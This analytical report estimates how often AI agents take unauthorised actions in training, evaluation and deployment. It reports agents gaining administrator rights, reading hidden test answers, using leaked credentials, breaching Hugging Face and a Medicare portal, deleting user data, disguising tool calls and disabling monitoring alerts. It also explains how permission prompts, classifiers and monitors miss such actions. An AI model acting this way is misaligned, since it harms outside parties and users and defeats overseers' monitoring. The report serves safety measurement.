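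Users approve 97% of commands, up from 93% in Anthropic's first account of automatic mode. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

The experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, then replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

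Many users also reduce the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that new users approved actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of these interruptions prevent harm, but others come after the action has taken effect.

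These figures give a rough estimate of c for Claude Code before the classifier became the default. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the 75% of interactive sessions that started with permission requests turned on, and none in the rest, c was about 10%. If broad rules let half of the dangerous commands in the sessions with requests turned on run without a request, c was about 5%. If the classifier replaced human review in the same 75% of sessions and caught 89% of dangerous commands, as it did in the experiment, c would be 67%.

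The classifier's miss rate is uncertain. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In later tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. The attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so this result may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

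The advantage over human review may also be smaller in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic mode, a ratio of 2.6. The catch rates in the experiment imply a ratio of nearly eight. If harmful attempts were equally common in both groups and the classifier stopped 83% to 89% of them, people would have stopped about 55% to 71%.

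That is probably too favourable to human review. Automatic mode lets agents work longer without interruption, so those sessions may have included more attempts. The flagged sessions were also a selected group, and users chose which mode to use. But the comparison suggests that 13.6% could be too low for people working on their own projects.

Automatic review is spreading beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The change would raise c for users who had been approving requests without reading them, and could lower it for users who had checked each one carefully.

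### Estimates for each setting

No developer has measured x or c for a whole setting, so the ranges below are assumptions based on this evidence. They describe averages over a year.

| Setting | Exposure share, x | Catch share, c | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before July 2026 | 0.01% to 5% | 0% to 20% | Routes out for 0.5% to 50% of actions, with 2% to 10% of those actions using them; little review before actions ran |
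| Training after the changes | 0.001% to 1% | 0% to 80% | Routes out for 0.1% to 20% of actions, with 1% to 5% using them; blocking classifiers in some environments, with no published catch rate |
| Evaluation | 0.01% to 10% | 0% to 80% | Routes out for 0.1% to 50% of actions, with 10% to 20% using them, because security tests encourage probing; real-time review in some tests |
| Internal use | 5% to 80% | 20% to 90% | Real code and accounts; automatic review is the default for Claude Code at Anthropic, but practice elsewhere is less clear |
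| Deployment | 5% to 80% | 5% to 70% | Real files and accounts; estimates of c from Claude Code, with a quarter of sessions unreviewed |

Amazon's figures fall within the first row. If s was 10% and 2% of the actions in open sandboxes used the connection, x was 0.2%. A developer that trains mainly on live web tasks could be near the top of the range, and one that trains on mathematics with a sealed calculator would be below it.

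The share of actions that are exposed and would get past a check if unwanted is x × (1 − c). In the table, this share is at least 1.5% for deployment and at most 1% for training after the changes. Before the changes, the training share could have been as high as 5%, so the ranges overlapped. Deployment therefore probably has the higher share at most developers, but a developer with poorly isolated training and carefully restricted products could be an exception.

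### When 1% is more than 100%

A small exposure share can still produce a large number of exposed actions. Suppose a developer's agents take 20 billion actions in training in a year, and 1% of them are exposed. Suppose also that the developer has few customers, and their agents take 100 million actions, all exposed. Training then has 200 million exposed actions, twice as many as deployment.

Differences in c could widen the gap. If nothing in training stops unwanted actions beforehand and checks in deployment stop 60% of them, multiplying the number of exposed actions by (1 − c) gives 200 million for training and 40 million for deployment. Training would then cause five times as many side effects if exposed actions were equally likely to be unwanted in both settings.

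The result is very different for a developer with many customers. The earlier examples had 88 billion actions in training and 104 billion in deployment. If 1% of the training actions and 40% of the deployment actions are exposed, the totals are 0.88 billion in training and 41.6 billion in deployment, about 47 times as many. For the totals to be equal, 47% of training actions would have to be exposed. Even if every sandbox had a route out all year, agents would have to use it in nearly half of their actions. That is unlikely for coding agents, which spend much of their time reading files, editing code and running tests inside the sandbox.

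## Estimating how often exposed actions are unwanted

The comparisons of exposed actions above assume that q, the chance that an exposed action attempts something unauthorised, is the same in training and deployment. This chance may differ even if the model's weights are identical, because the tasks, instructions and consequences of a mistake differ. No developer has published q for either setting. Published rates are per training episode, per output or per test run, so they need converting before comparison.

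### What raises q in training

Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, because the model learns nothing from a group of identical rollouts. The generator therefore adds some randomness to the model's choices, and the model occasionally does something strange. In a large run, even very rare behaviour occurs many times. Behaviour that occurs in one rollout in 10,000 would occur about 820 times in the earlier example of 8.19 million rollouts.

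The reward then affects whether the strange behaviour becomes common, and broken tasks reinforce shortcuts especially strongly. Suppose a task is impossible because a file is missing. Seven of eight rollouts fail honestly, and the eighth gets the answer through an opening that the developer didn't intend. The average reward is 0.125, so the shortcut's reward is 0.875 above average, and the update makes the shortcut more likely. If the task were solvable and four other rollouts had succeeded honestly, the shortcut's reward would be only 0.375 above average, and the update would reinforce the honest methods too.

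OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes real cases in which agents were rewarded for unwanted actions during training. One task told an agent to give a post on a practice social media site a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored the machine, gained administrator rights and changed the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to read the hidden original and copied it. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but unreliable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to find them all in a large run.

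Safety training may also be unfinished in a model's intermediate versions. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around restrictions mostly in earlier versions and less often in the final one. Training can also lower q if the reward penalises unauthorised actions. OpenAI is extending such penalties to more of its reinforcement learning.

A model may also be less careful if it treats a task as an exercise. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.6 (a safety report that accompanies a new model) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. This appeared in some training tasks and seemed to become slightly more common during training. OpenAI says careless behaviour may come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. In a sealed sandbox that belief would be correct and mostly harmless,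 but it could cause harm in a sandbox with a route out.

### What raises q in deployment

Training tasks usually come with a test of success, while customers often leave the limits of a request unstated. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding products to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four deleted the password file. In a paired experiment, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement.

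The folder example also shows how real systems can differ from practice tasks. In a training sandbox, the next rollout starts with a fresh copy of every file, while a customer may have no other copy. A training test that only checked for leftover junk would reward an agent for deleting everything. Developers can write tests that penalise such damage, but they can't anticipate everything that matters on customers' machines.

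Agents also mistake questions for instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes agents that changed code when a developer had only asked for an explanation, and others that added infrastructure to a narrow task. Actions that exceeded the request made up 10.2% of the misalignment episodes it found. This is a share of failures, not of sessions or actions, so it can't be used as q.

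Deployed agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. Training tasks contain such instructions mainly when developers add them, whereas anyone can publish them on the open internet. Qu and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate problem from overreach, so their rates are little help in estimating how much it adds to q.

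### OpenAI's retrospective analysis

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final answers in its past training and evaluation rollouts. In the training runs behind the research model that drove the incident, cheating became more common over time. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure also rose over part of one run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate during one run, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This means q can stay constant while the unwanted actions become more severe.

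OpenAI examined these runs because they led to a model that misbehaved, so they are not a representative sample of its training. The review also searched for kinds of behaviour already seen in the incident, and it relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which can change even when behaviour does not. In the GPT‑5.6 tests, a monitor became better at detecting destructive actions partly because the new model described its plans more explicitly.

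If OpenAI's rate is a share of rollouts, longer rollouts could explain some of the rise in probing. If the chance of a tool call being unwanted stayed small and constant while rollouts lengthened as much as they did in Chen and colleagues' run, the share of rollouts with at least one unwanted call would rise to about two and a half times its starting value.

OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks come from evaluation. The July incident began during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. Participation in the message board could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed,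 which in some cases was far more than its products permit.

Even a small share of broken tasks could substantially raise the overall rate. Suppose agents do something unauthorised in 0.1% of rollouts on working tasks and, applying the factor of 47, in 4.7% of rollouts on broken ones. If 2% of tasks are broken, the overall rate is about 0.19%, and broken tasks account for about half of it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on an outside company. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, between 0.8% and 3.5% joined the attack. However, according to Redwood Research's web version of the same report (2026), over 90% of the 533 agents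 active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. The chance that an agent misbehaves can therefore depend heavily on whether it encounters others that already have.

### The hundredfold harness result

After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could be more than 100 times lower when a model ran with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) than with the simpler, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and the Codex harness in another.

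In the first section's example, we assumed that q was 3 times as high in training as in deployment, and training caused 60% as many side effects as deployment. If q were 100 times as high, training would cause 20 times as many side effects as deployment.

The experiment doesn't support that ratio, because it compared two ways of running the same cybersecurity evaluation, whereas training and deployment also differ in their tasks. Most customers don't ask agents to break into software. Not all developers train with a simpler harness than they deploy. Cursor trains with its product's harness, so the harness can't explain any difference in q there. Many customers also build their own harnesses and write their own system prompts. OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6 Sol's overreach could be more pronounced with prompts that emphasised persistence.

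A harness or an instruction may also have less effect on other kinds of unwanted action. Qu and colleagues found that one model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the harness, a factor of 25. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that an explicit prohibition completely stopped two models from bypassing file protections, but a third, Kimi K3, continued to do so. During Mythos Preview's training, prompting the model not to escalate its access didn't always work. Together with OpenAI's result, these findings suggest that the harness and prompt can change q greatly, but not by a fixed factor.

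### Measured rates

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives rates of unwanted actions for the same model family in training and internal use. It is probably the best public evidence for comparing the two settings. The table lists its main figures alongside results from independent tests, including *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks.

| Source | Setting | Behaviour | Rate |
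|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training | Attempting to bypass network restrictions | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Anthropic | Training | Succeeding in bypassing them | About 0.01% of episodes |
| Anthropic | Training | Escalating access after being blocked | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Anthropic | Internal use | Attempting to circumvent restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Anthropic | Internal use | Transferring data without authorisation | Under 0.0002% of completions |
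| Qu and colleagues | Tests, three permissive harnesses | Any out-of-scope action | 5.4% to 27.7% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | Tests, a harness that asks before continuing | Any out-of-scope action | 0.2% to 4.5% of runs |
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | Tests of file management | Modifying unrelated files | Up to 21.5% of cases |
| Lim and Neo | Real sessions continued by a simulated user | The overreach each scenario invites | 1% to 94% of sessions |

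The independent tests found much higher rates than Anthropic's internal figures, partly because the tests invite overreach. For example, Qu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent triggered more of its traps than a cautious one did. The tests also count minor faults, whereas Anthropic's figures cover specific and mostly serious behaviour.

Lim and Neo's study is closer to ordinary use. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through, then had another model play the user and steer each session towards one of three situations. The results depended more on the situation than on which of three recent models was being tested. When a model's own password failed and a colleague's was available nearby, the model used the colleague's in only 1% to 6% of sessions. Overall, about seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score for overreach.

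To estimate a rate for ordinary use from tests like these, one would multiply the rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, then add the results. If a rejected password and a usable alternative appeared together in one session in 1,000, a misuse rate of 1% to 6% would affect one to six sessions in 100,000. Nobody has published how often these situations arise in deployment, so the test results alone don't determine q.

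Developers can observe ordinary use more directly. OpenAI simulated internal use of GPT‑5.6 Sol by replaying the start of real sessions and letting the model continue them. Compared with its predecessor, GPT‑5.5, the model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, although OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. In one real case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others and ran destructive cleanup on them. OpenAI warns that its internal results don't directly measure the safety of outside use.

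The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models a record of AI safety research being sabotaged and measured how often they continued the sabotage. Claude Opus 5 did so in 0.1% of samples and Mythos 5 in 13.6%, according to results reproduced in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The institute cautions that the models could tell these tests from real use when asked, so the results may not carry over to deployment.

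### Converting a rate per rollout into a rate per action

If each of a rollout's k actions has the same independent chance h of being unwanted, the share p of rollouts with at least one unwanted action is

p = 1 − (1 − h)^k

When rates are small, the rate per action (h) is approximately the rate per episode (p) divided by the number of actions per episode (k). Anthropic found escalation of access in about 0.2% of training episodes, which is about 0.004% of actions if we assume 50 actions per episode. The upper bound on circumvention in internal use is 0.01% of completions, or about the same share of actions if each completion contains one tool call. Before conversion to rates per action, the training figure looks at least 20 times as high as the internal one, but afterwards it is less than half the internal bound. The behaviours are not identical and the true internal rate could be far below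 its bound, so these figures don't show which setting has the higher rate of unwanted actions.

Unwanted actions also tend to cluster within rollouts, because an agent that starts working around a restriction may take several steps to do so. If affected rollouts contain m unwanted actions on average, the rate per action is p × m ÷ k. With m = 10, the 0.004% above becomes 0.04%.

The rate still covers all actions, while q covers only exposed ones. Suppose a developer runs a million episodes of 50 actions each, and agents bypass the network restrictions in 0.01% of them, as in Mythos Preview's training. If agents take five unauthorised actions on the internet in each of these 100 episodes, the total is 500. The value of q then depends on how many other exposed actions there are:

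| Exposure share, x | Exposed actions | q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 500 | 100% |

In the last row, every exposed action comes from a bypass, so all are unwanted. A well-sealed training system can therefore have a very high q and still cause few side effects. H depends on the product x × q, which is 0.001% in all three rows. Unwanted actions through approved connections would add to that product.

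For this reason, x and q shouldn't vary independently in an estimate for training. Combining their highest plausible values would imply that agents use approved access heavily and that nearly all of that use is unauthorised.

### False positives and misses

Monitors make mistakes, which matter more when the behaviour is rare. If r is the true rate, t is the share of unwanted actions that the monitor flags, and f is the share of acceptable actions that it flags by mistake, the observed rate is

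o = r × t + (1 − r) × f

Suppose 100 of a million actions are unwanted, and a monitor flags 80% of them and 0.1% of the rest. It correctly flags 80 actions and wrongly flags about 1,000. In total, the monitor flags about 0.108% of all actions, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

Rearranging the formula gives r = (o − f) ÷ (t − f), but the result is very sensitive to f. If the developer thought the false-positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.023%, more than twice the true rate. Having people check the flagged actions is safer. They would confirm 80, giving an estimate of 0.008%.

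Checking flagged actions doesn't find the 20 unwanted actions that the monitor missed, which make up roughly one in 50,000 of the about 999,000 unflagged actions. The developer would need to check a random sample of about 150,000 unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Unless a developer does this or plants known examples of unwanted actions, a very low reported rate could be partly due to a weak monitor.

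Agents may also try to hide what they do. METR found that agents had disguised some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the July evaluation, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Comparing training with deployment adds another source of error if their monitors differ. Suppose the true rates of unwanted actions are equal, but the training monitor catches 80% of them and the deployment monitor catches 40%. The rate would then appear twice as high in training. For Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had a model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and then scored the summaries. It monitored internal use with a separate system. Small counts also add some uncertainty. If Anthropic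 sampled 300,000 training episodes, a rate of 0.01% would be only 30 cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.007% to 0.014%.

### Estimates of q

The ranges below are assumptions for later calculations, based on the evidence above. They describe attempts before any person or automatic check stops them.

| Setting | Range for q | Middle value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.02% to 100% | 0.5% | Mythos Preview's bypass rate, with assumed actions per episode; high q applies only when x is very low |
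| Evaluation | 0.1% to 50% | — | One major incident and deliberately difficult tests; too little evidence for a middle value |
| Internal use | 0.002% to 0.5% | 0.05% | Anthropic's bound per completion, adjusted for exposure and widened for ordinary overreach |
| Deployment | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | Internal use, with allowance for ambiguous requests and hostile inputs |

The deployment range can be checked by converting it to a rate per session. If a session has 40 actions, 40% of them are exposed, and unwanted actions occur independently, a q of 1% means that about 15% of sessions contain at least one unwanted exposed action. That falls within the range from Qu and colleagues' tests of permissive harnesses, so ordinary work would have to lead to overreach about as often as scenarios designed to provoke it. At 0.1%, about 1.6% of sessions are affected, which seems more plausible if minor unrequested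 edits count.

The middle values imply that an exposed action is five times as likely to be unwanted in training as in deployment, mostly because few exposed actions in training are legitimate. For a developer that trains heavily on live web tasks, x could be 5% and q only 0.02%, a fifth of the middle value for deployment.

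## Checking the estimate against recorded incidents

The middle values from earlier sections imply far more unwanted actions in deployment than in training. With 88 billion training actions, 0.2% of them exposed and 0.5% of those unwanted, agents would attempt 880,000 unauthorised actions a year beyond their sandboxes. With 104 billion deployment actions, 40% of them exposed and 0.1% of those unwanted, the number is about 42 million. Yet most publicly known incidents seem to come from training or evaluation. Either the estimate is badly wrong, or people find and report incidents at very different rates in the two settings. The second explanation fits the evidence better, but the evidence is too thin to confirm the estimate.

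### The recorded cases

The table lists some of the better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. It leaves out deliberate misuse, where the agent does what its user wants. For example, it omits a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A leak caused by an attacker's hidden instructions would be included, because the agent's user didn't want it. A dash marks a detail that is not established.

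| Setting | Case | Agents or actions | Outside parties | Consequence | Time to detection | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI, May 2026 | — | A Hugging Face user | Agent used a leaked credential | Staff noticed related activity that month | OpenAI |
| Training | OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | One agent | A public chatbot | Unapproved queries | About 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitor |
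| Evaluation | OpenAI's package server, 26 June to 5 July 2026 | — | None known | Agents took control of an internal server, which later failed | One day to first alert, nine to shutdown | OpenAI |
| Evaluation | Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June 2026 | One model | The wallet's owner | Unauthorised payment | Over two months | OpenAI |
| Evaluation | Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | About 700 agents | Hugging Face and users of other services | Agents ran code on production systems and copied private data | Within five days | Hugging Face |
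| Evaluation | Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | — | Three organisations | Unauthorised access | Found in a later review | Anthropic |
| Evaluation | UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Outside internet services | Unsanctioned use of accounts and services | — | The institute |
| Unclear | German wiki, 2026 | About 18,000 messages in six weeks | The wiki's operators and users | Agents used the site as a message board | — | OpenAI and outside researchers |
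| Unclear | Australian Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | One agent | Services Australia | Agent read non-public files and created a test file | About 54 days | OpenAI |
| Unclear | United Nations data hub, 2026 | Over 16,000 scans in three months | United Nations | Repeated scanning | — | — |
| Internal use | OpenAI's monitoring system, disclosed October 2026 | Agents on two coding tasks | None listed | Agents weakened the system and turned off alerts | — | OpenAI |
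| Deployment | Replit, July 2025 | One agent | A customer | Agent deleted a live database | Soon afterwards | The customer |
| Deployment | OpenClaw, February 2026 | One agent | A user | Agent deleted emails | While it was happening | The user |

### Training and evaluation

The recorded training cases had fairly small effects on outsiders. The May events began with a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it linked to files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet and failed, but it left a file on a shared package server. Within days, agents in another training run were leaving notes there for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. The known effect on an outsider came on 13 May, when an agent used the leaked credential of a user of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

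On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one of the agents published a small application. OpenAI says this happened in a separate research workload but doesn't say whether that workload was for training or evaluation.

In the September case, an agent trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues sent queries to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which summarises OpenAI's report of 25 September, places the agent in a training environment. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the model as being both trained and evaluated. A monitor flagged the queries after about 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the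 run. An agent that acts every 36 seconds could take 250 actions in that time.

OpenAI then found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. Its monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than the company expected. OpenAI had also misinterpreted some alerts. When an agent's requests reached outside services but didn't get the information it was looking for, OpenAI's process took this as a sign that the agent had stayed contained. A fast alert in one case therefore doesn't show that the monitor catches most cases.

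At least one recorded training case comes from another company. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just*, a LessWrong post, describes an Alibaba-affiliated agent that began using chips to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. If the chips were the developer's own, the mining didn't necessarily harm any outsider, but it still counts as a side effect because the owner hadn't authorised it.

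The most serious known case, the July attack on Hugging Face, happened during evaluation. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (programs that process users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts on two other services. Hugging Face counted "many thousands of individual actions", according to Scientific American.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 20 July, after the two companies compared stolen credentials, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise this if the target had been a small organisation with no security team.

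The attack happened while the agents were being tested, so it does not count toward the training total, even though earlier training had shaped the model that led it. Citing it as an example of what happens in training would overstate the harm done there.

The evaluation cases also show how much an incident rate can depend on the test. Anthropic found three breaches in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one per 47,000 runs if each breach came from a single run. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high.

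Much of that difference comes from what each organisation was counting. The institute's agents had open internet access while they tried to break into a simulated network, and its count includes actions much less serious than a breach. OpenAI reports that its GPT‑5.6 Sol model took two unsanctioned actions, including registering accounts with outside providers. The institute says one possible cause is that it hadn't explicitly told agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary training.

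### Cases with no clear setting

Several of the best-known incidents can't be confidently assigned to training or evaluation. Accounts differ on whether the agents that posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki were being trained or tested. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents wrote to several internet sites, so the wiki may be only one of the sites involved.

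An agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI identified the breach about 54 days later, in a review of both evaluation and training runs, and told the Australian government 30 days after that.

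Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises a New York Times report on this and three other attempts in May and June. The other targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the public data site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In all four cases, the agents were doing ordinary data-gathering work and had not been told to test anyone's security. The same request could be a training task, an evaluation or a customer's question, so we can't tell from the work which setting the agents were in.

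Even the order of events is uncertain. Hensley dates the attempt on the health institute to 20–21 June, after the Medicare breach, while Information Age reports that the agent tried the institute first.

Press and legal accounts that use the word "testing" also don't show whether incidents happened in training or evaluation. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, writes that agents targeted the websites of the US Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission "during testing". California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". But the complaint also uses "testing sessions" for work that includes training,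 so these cases could be mostly training, mostly evaluation or an even mixture.

Some incidents could have come from either training or evaluation, and there are enough of them to change the comparison between training and deployment. Suppose that 10 of 100 incidents are known to come from training, 20 from evaluation and 10 from deployment, and that the other 60 could be from either training or evaluation. Training would then have between 10 and 70 incidents, which is one to seven times as many as deployment. This range doesn't account for incidents that nobody found.

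### Deployment errors

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. He had told it not to make any changes. The agent then told him the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the error.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the open-source personal agent OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails, although she had told it to ask first. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

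Both cases probably became well known because the users had large audiences and the mistakes were dramatic. Someone whose agent deletes an afternoon's work may restore a backup and tell nobody. Researchers who examine session logs find many more problems than appear in the press. For example, Anthropic found seriously harmful actions in its flagged Claude Code sessions, but few of them seem to have become public as individual incidents.

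The estimate of 42 million unwanted attempts a year works out to about eight per user per year, before any are stopped, because the underlying example assumed 5 million weekly users. That seems plausible for people who use a coding agent several times a week, if most of the attempts are small, such as an unrequested change to a file.

The serious cases are harder to reconcile with the record. If one attempt in 1,000 causes a loss that angers the user, and one in 100 of those users complains publicly, there would be about 420 public complaints a year about one product. Nobody seems to have counted such complaints across forums, social media and bug trackers. A count of a few hundred would support the estimate. If a thorough search found only a handful, either the rate of unwanted actions would have to be lower or serious losses rarer than one in 1,000.

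### Why raw counts are misleading

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many side effects occur, how many of them become public, and how many are grouped into one incident:

R = H × f ÷ m

The number of recorded incidents is R = Hf/m, where H is the number of side effects, f is the share of them that become public, and m is the average number of public side effects in each incident. If training causes 880,000 side effects, 10% become public, and each incident contains 1,000 public side effects, the record will contain 88 training incidents. If deployment causes 42 million side effects, one in a million becomes public, and each is reported separately, the record will contain 42 deployment incidents. Training would then have about twice as many recorded incidents, even though deployment had caused nearly 50 times as many side effects.

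In training and evaluation, f is probably higher than in deployment because all the agents belong to one company, which can search its logs for every similar case once it discovers a problem. OpenAI did this after July. A company that serves outside customers often can't tell whether a command ran or whether the customer wanted the result.

People also miss problems in their own agents' work. OpenAI automatically monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor found every incident that staff had reported and others that would have gone undetected. If staff at an AI laboratory overlook misbehaviour, ordinary customers probably overlook at least as much.

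Outside researchers have a different bias, since they can only find what agents leave in public. According to Willison, the researchers who uncovered the wiki messages began with a general question about whether other AI agents had left traces on the internet. That kind of search can find thousands of messages on an open website, but not an agent that deletes a file on a customer's laptop or reads private data without leaving a visible trace.

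Disclosure also depends on each company's choices. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI already knew about the wiki messages while it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack. In its later statement, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and that it was past time to set standards for reporting such cases. It published its first six reports under a new framework in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A rise in reports after such a change may have little to do with how agents behave.

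The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI accounts for most of the non-deployment cases in the table, partly because it has published many reports and faced unusual scrutiny. It argues that California has singled it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found intrusions by their own systems. A laboratory may have no published incidents because its training is safer or because it has not looked for them.

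Public databases inherit these biases and can add errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to classify press articles. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists the cloud company Modal among the companies that agents breached. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an agent had broken into an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, and Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. A database could also count one event as several incidents if it failed to group the articles about it.

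### One incident, thousands of actions

Even a complete list of incidents would be a poor measure of unwanted actions, because one incident can include many actions. The table has one row for the agent that queried a chatbot in September and one row for the agents that scanned the United Nations data hub. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) reports that the scans took place over three months, an average of nearly 180 a day.

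Counting actions brings the record closer to the estimate. If each scan or wiki message took one action, these alone add up to about 34,000 actions, or 4% of the 880,000 predicted for training. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's agents had created nearly a million links containing encoded information. If each link took a separate action, this case would exceed the annual prediction, but a single command can create many links.

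This is only a rough check, because some of these actions probably happened in evaluation and the prediction covers only training. The total also depends on what a developer counts. During the July attack, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board on OpenAI's own server. These exchanges count as unauthorised use of a system, but a developer that counted only effects on outside parties would exclude them.

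Grouping has the opposite effect in deployment. If the same agent makes the same mistake on 1,000 customers' computers, each customer sees one error and may not know about the others. Unless the provider connects the errors, the record will contain 1,000 small complaints or, more likely, none.

### What the review of past runs adds

OpenAI's retrospective review also helps check the estimated number of training actions. According to a description quoted by Information Age, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This is a much better lower bound than the "millions of model rollouts" that OpenAI had mentioned before. Two billion runs of 50 actions each would total 100 billion actions, close to the earlier example of 88 billion. At 20 actions per run, the total would be 40 billion.

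The agreement is encouraging, but it could be partly a coincidence. The review may cover more than a year, it combines training with evaluation, and OpenAI may use "run" for something other than a single rollout. Still, the review makes an annual total of only a few million rollouts very unlikely for OpenAI.

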